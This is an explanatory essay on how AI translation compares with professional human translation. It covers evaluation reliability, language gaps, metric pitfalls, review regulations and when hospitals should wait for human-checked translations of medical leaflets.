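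For many ordinary texts in large languages, a publisher can no longer assume that a professional translation would be better than the best machine translation. This weakens an argument that professional associations often make, but not the case for having someone check sentences where a mistake could cause harm against the source, because human translations need that check too. As Kocmi and colleagues point out, professionals produced the human translations in the contest, but those translations didn't necessarily get the further revision that a sworn translation or a published novel would.

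### How firm the comparison is

One annotator scored all the translations from English to Czech, and another scored all those from Czech to German. If either disliked the human translator's style, no other annotator's scores could offset it. Agreement was low among the 39 annotators for English to Chinese, whose scores for the same passages had an average correlation of 0.23.

The annotators may also have worked too fast to catch every error. The English-to-Ukrainian annotators spent an average of 0.3 seconds per English word. That is about as long as it takes to read one text, but they were supposed to read two, compare them, mark the errors and choose a score. An annotator in a hurry will notice awkward wording more readily than a changed number. Because language models produce smooth text, rushed annotation could favour them.

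*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* shows that translators can find many more errors when they spend more time on each passage. Thirteen professional translators re-examined English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 contest, seven by machines and one by a human. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage of roughly 35 words, compared with 34 seconds in the original evaluation. They marked an average of 4.66 errors per passage, compared with 0.65 in the original.

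At that pace, checking a 500-word leaflet would take about an hour and a half, three times the half hour a reviser would normally need. Only some of the extra time would go on finding dangerous errors, because the translators also classified each fault and gave the passage separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

The human translation did worse against the machines in the closer reading. In the original evaluation it had the lowest penalty of the eight, 0.99 points per passage. The experts gave it 9.38 points, nearly the penalty for two major errors, which put it third behind Dubformer (8.21) and Claude 3.5 (9.27). When the experts' accuracy and fluency scores were averaged, the human translation and Dubformer were almost equal, at 83.94 and 83.87.

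According to the study, the best systems may have overtaken the human translator in accuracy but still lag in fluency. Many people would expect the reverse, and the finding should worry anyone who treats a professional's translation as the safe default. But the study covers only one language pair, and one set of human translations can't represent the whole profession. The result also doesn't show which errors were dangerous. A system can make fewer mistakes than a person overall and still make more that reverse an instruction.

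### Languages and texts where AI falls behind

Annotators had to test every system to find the best one in each row of the table, but a clinic has to choose one beforehand. In Icelandic, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.6, GPT-4.1 scored 68.0 and Claude 4 scored 47.8. In Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 scored 77.0 and Gemini scored 60.6. The claim that "AI now translates as well as people" therefore means little without the name of the system and the language.

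Automatic scores could have misled the Icelandic clinic. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first for Icelandic on those scores, but human annotators gave it 63.2, about 24 points below the human translators. Its developers had used automatic scores as a training signal, which Kocmi and colleagues suggest may explain the difference between the automatic and human results.

*In the Blind* (2026) collected translations from several models and used automatic scores to help choose the best. Asked to translate one film dialogue into Kazakh, the model EuroLLM wrote fluent Russian, and its version scored best on all three automatic measures. A separate language check caught the error. A Kazakh reader would also notice it immediately, but staff at an English-speaking clinic would see only Cyrillic letters, which both languages use. Another model, HY-MT1.5, used the wrong script in 375 of 3,277 documents,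 all 375 of which were supposed to be in Armenian or Kazakh.

For translations into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, annotators gave the best AI system 9.8 out of 100 and the human translators 9.6. Both scores are too low for the near tie to show that AI has reached human quality. The four annotators also agreed poorly with one another (0.17), so their scores may be unreliable. A hospital that needs a Maasai leaflet can't solve the problem simply by ordering a human translation. It has to find a translator whose work other Maasai speakers understand, and perhaps test the leaflet with a few patients.

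Speech was the hardest material for most language pairs. The best system from English to Russian scored 94.8 on fiction but 77.0 on speech, and the best from English to Italian scored 87.0 and 71.9. Kocmi and colleagues think mistakes in the automatic transcripts were the likely cause. The gap is partly artificial, because they chose the speech recordings, but not the fiction, for difficulty. Still, a hospital should not assume that a system that translates its leaflets well will do equally well with the nurse's video.

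The contest doesn't answer the hospital's main question, because it included no medical leaflets and Spanish was not one of its target languages. Current systems probably translate into Spanish very well, since it has far more training text than Icelandic, but the hospital still doesn't know how often they reverse a dosage instruction. It would learn more from auditing a random sample of its own leaflets than from any general ranking.

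### The 2026 evaluation

WMT's 2026 contest is less suited to comparing machines with people who translate from scratch. WMT (2026) encouraged post-editing for the human translations and planned no human translations for many language pairs. A post-edited translation that beats the machines shows the value of a reviser, but not whether a person translating from scratch would have done as well.

In the automatic ranking by Kim and colleagues, post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3 across all the pairs in which they appeared, and human translations from scratch had an average rank of 13.3. A language model did the scoring, so this is weak evidence until human judgements confirm it. If they do, a hospital that can afford one bilingual professional would usually do better to have her correct an AI translation than translate from scratch.

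### Rules that require a human reviewer

Some rules settle the matter in advance for the most important texts. The US health regulation 45 CFR 92.201(c)(3) required a qualified human translator to review machine translation of critical text. The hospital's leaflet is a clear case, because a patient could be hurt by one missing word. (A US hospital should check the current regulation before relying on this wording, since federal language policy can change with the administration.)

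Such a rule is easier to follow than a general duty to be careful. A hospital manager only has to recognise that a text is critical and find a reviewer, rather than estimate the translation system's error rate, which few managers could do. The rule also gives a translator a reason to refuse when the manager wants a leaflet published the same afternoon.

Human review can't guarantee a correct leaflet, since professional post-editors also miss critical errors. A rule could require more than one reviewer, or a separate check of each dose and negation, but this would raise the cost and might lead hospitals to translate fewer documents.

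The main objection to requiring review is that a hospital that can find a reviewer for Spanish but not for Maasai may obey the rule by giving its Maasai-speaking patients no translation. This would protect the hospital from complaints about bad translations, but a patient who can't read the English leaflet could still take the wrong dose. A sensible rule would also require the hospital to offer an alternative, such as a telephone interpreter, when no reviewer is available.

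The notice from the Office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada is more permissive, since it requires professional review only for high-impact texts. Skipping review seems reasonable for a note about a meeting room, but an employee has to recognise which documents are high-impact, often without being able to read one of the two versions.

In the American search cases, the courts decided after the event whether these particular drivers had understood and agreed, so nobody had to define "critical text" beforehand. Losing 14 pounds of drugs as evidence also gives police a strong reason to use a proper form next time. Penalties after the event suit medicine less well, because a court can't undo an overdose the way it can exclude evidence from a search.

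### Waiting for a human translation

A reviewer or translator may take a day or a week, during which the patient has nothing to read. The earlier formula, which compared an unchecked translation with no translation, can be extended to include this delay.

As before, let *B* be the good that a correct translation does, *H* the harm that a misleading one does, and *p* the chance that the AI translation misleads. Let *q* be the same chance for the human version, and let *s* be the share of the benefit that is left by the time it arrives. Waiting is better if

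*s* × (1 − *q*) × *B* − *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a misleading instruction does 99 times as much harm as a correct one does good, so *B* = 1 and *H* = 99. The AI translation misleads once in 200 times (*p* = 0.005) and the human version once in 500 (*q* = 0.002). The value of publishing the AI translation at once is

0.995 − 0.005 × 99 = 0.50.

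The value of waiting is 0.998 × *s* − 0.198. This is higher than 0.50 if *s* is more than about 0.70, so the hospital should wait if more than about 70 percent of the benefit will remain.

If a hospital will hand out a leaflet for five years, it loses almost nothing by publishing it a week late, so it should wait. A patient going home tonight with new tablets needs the instructions now, and a translation next week may be of little use. The hospital could use the AI version for most of the instructions and have a telephone interpreter explain the lines about doses and stopping the medicine. The call might take five minutes, and the patient could ask questions.

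The answer also depends on whether the human translation is safer. If both versions mislead equally often, *p* equals *q* and waiting only loses time. The WMT results suggest that, for some languages and ordinary texts, unrevised human translations may already mislead as often as AI ones. But the hospital can have a person check the AI translation instead, and a competent check should lower the risk further, whether a person or an AI wrote the first version.

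### Relatives, staff and no translation

Patients often have a relative who can translate immediately. A daughter who speaks both languages can ask the nurse what a sentence means, notice when her father looks confused, and correct herself. Software translating a leaflet usually does none of this. But the daughter may not know the word for an anticoagulant, and may soften bad news or answer for her father. The hospital can't judge the accuracy of her translation or of the Spanish leaflet.

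The same is true of a bilingual receptionist. Speaking Spanish at home is a different skill from comparing two medical texts, as the student post-editors' mistakes suggest. Relatives and untrained staff are most useful as a second source of information. If the daughter says that the doctor told her father to keep taking the tablets but the leaflet says to stop, they know to ask.

Leaving a text untranslated usually carries risks too. A patient who can't read the English leaflet will guess, rely on memory or translate it with a phone. Misunderstandings like the one behind the death that Hibbs described can happen without translation software. A hospital that refuses to use AI and offers no interpreter leaves the patient to choose a translation app, probably without a warning about errors in negations and numbers.

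### When unreviewed translation is worth the risk

Unreviewed translation is most useful when people need it quickly, can spot any errors themselves, and can easily recover from them. If an app sends a visitor to the wrong floor, the visitor will find out on arrival and ask again. The cyclists could tell that the road sign was wrong. An employee who gets an odd French summary of a meeting can ask a colleague what was decided.

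AI translation does most harm when someone takes a serious step based on one sentence and nothing reveals the mistake in time. Police officers arrested a man over a mistranslated greeting, and a patient might give up treatment because the translation left out a "no". Average quality is a poor guide in these cases, because even a system that beats human translators over thousands of passages can be wrong about the one sentence someone is about to act on.

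In three of the cases from police work and public broadcasting, a simple precaution was probably available: an Arabic speaker, a printed consent form, or a fixed list of names. So the hospital can let staff use AI freely for directions and appointments, but require them to bring in a person who knows both languages before they change a treatment, ask for consent or act on an apparent threat. If staff can't find such a person in time, they can still use the translation in an emergency, but they should ask the patient to explain the instruction back to them and have someone check the translation as soon as possible.
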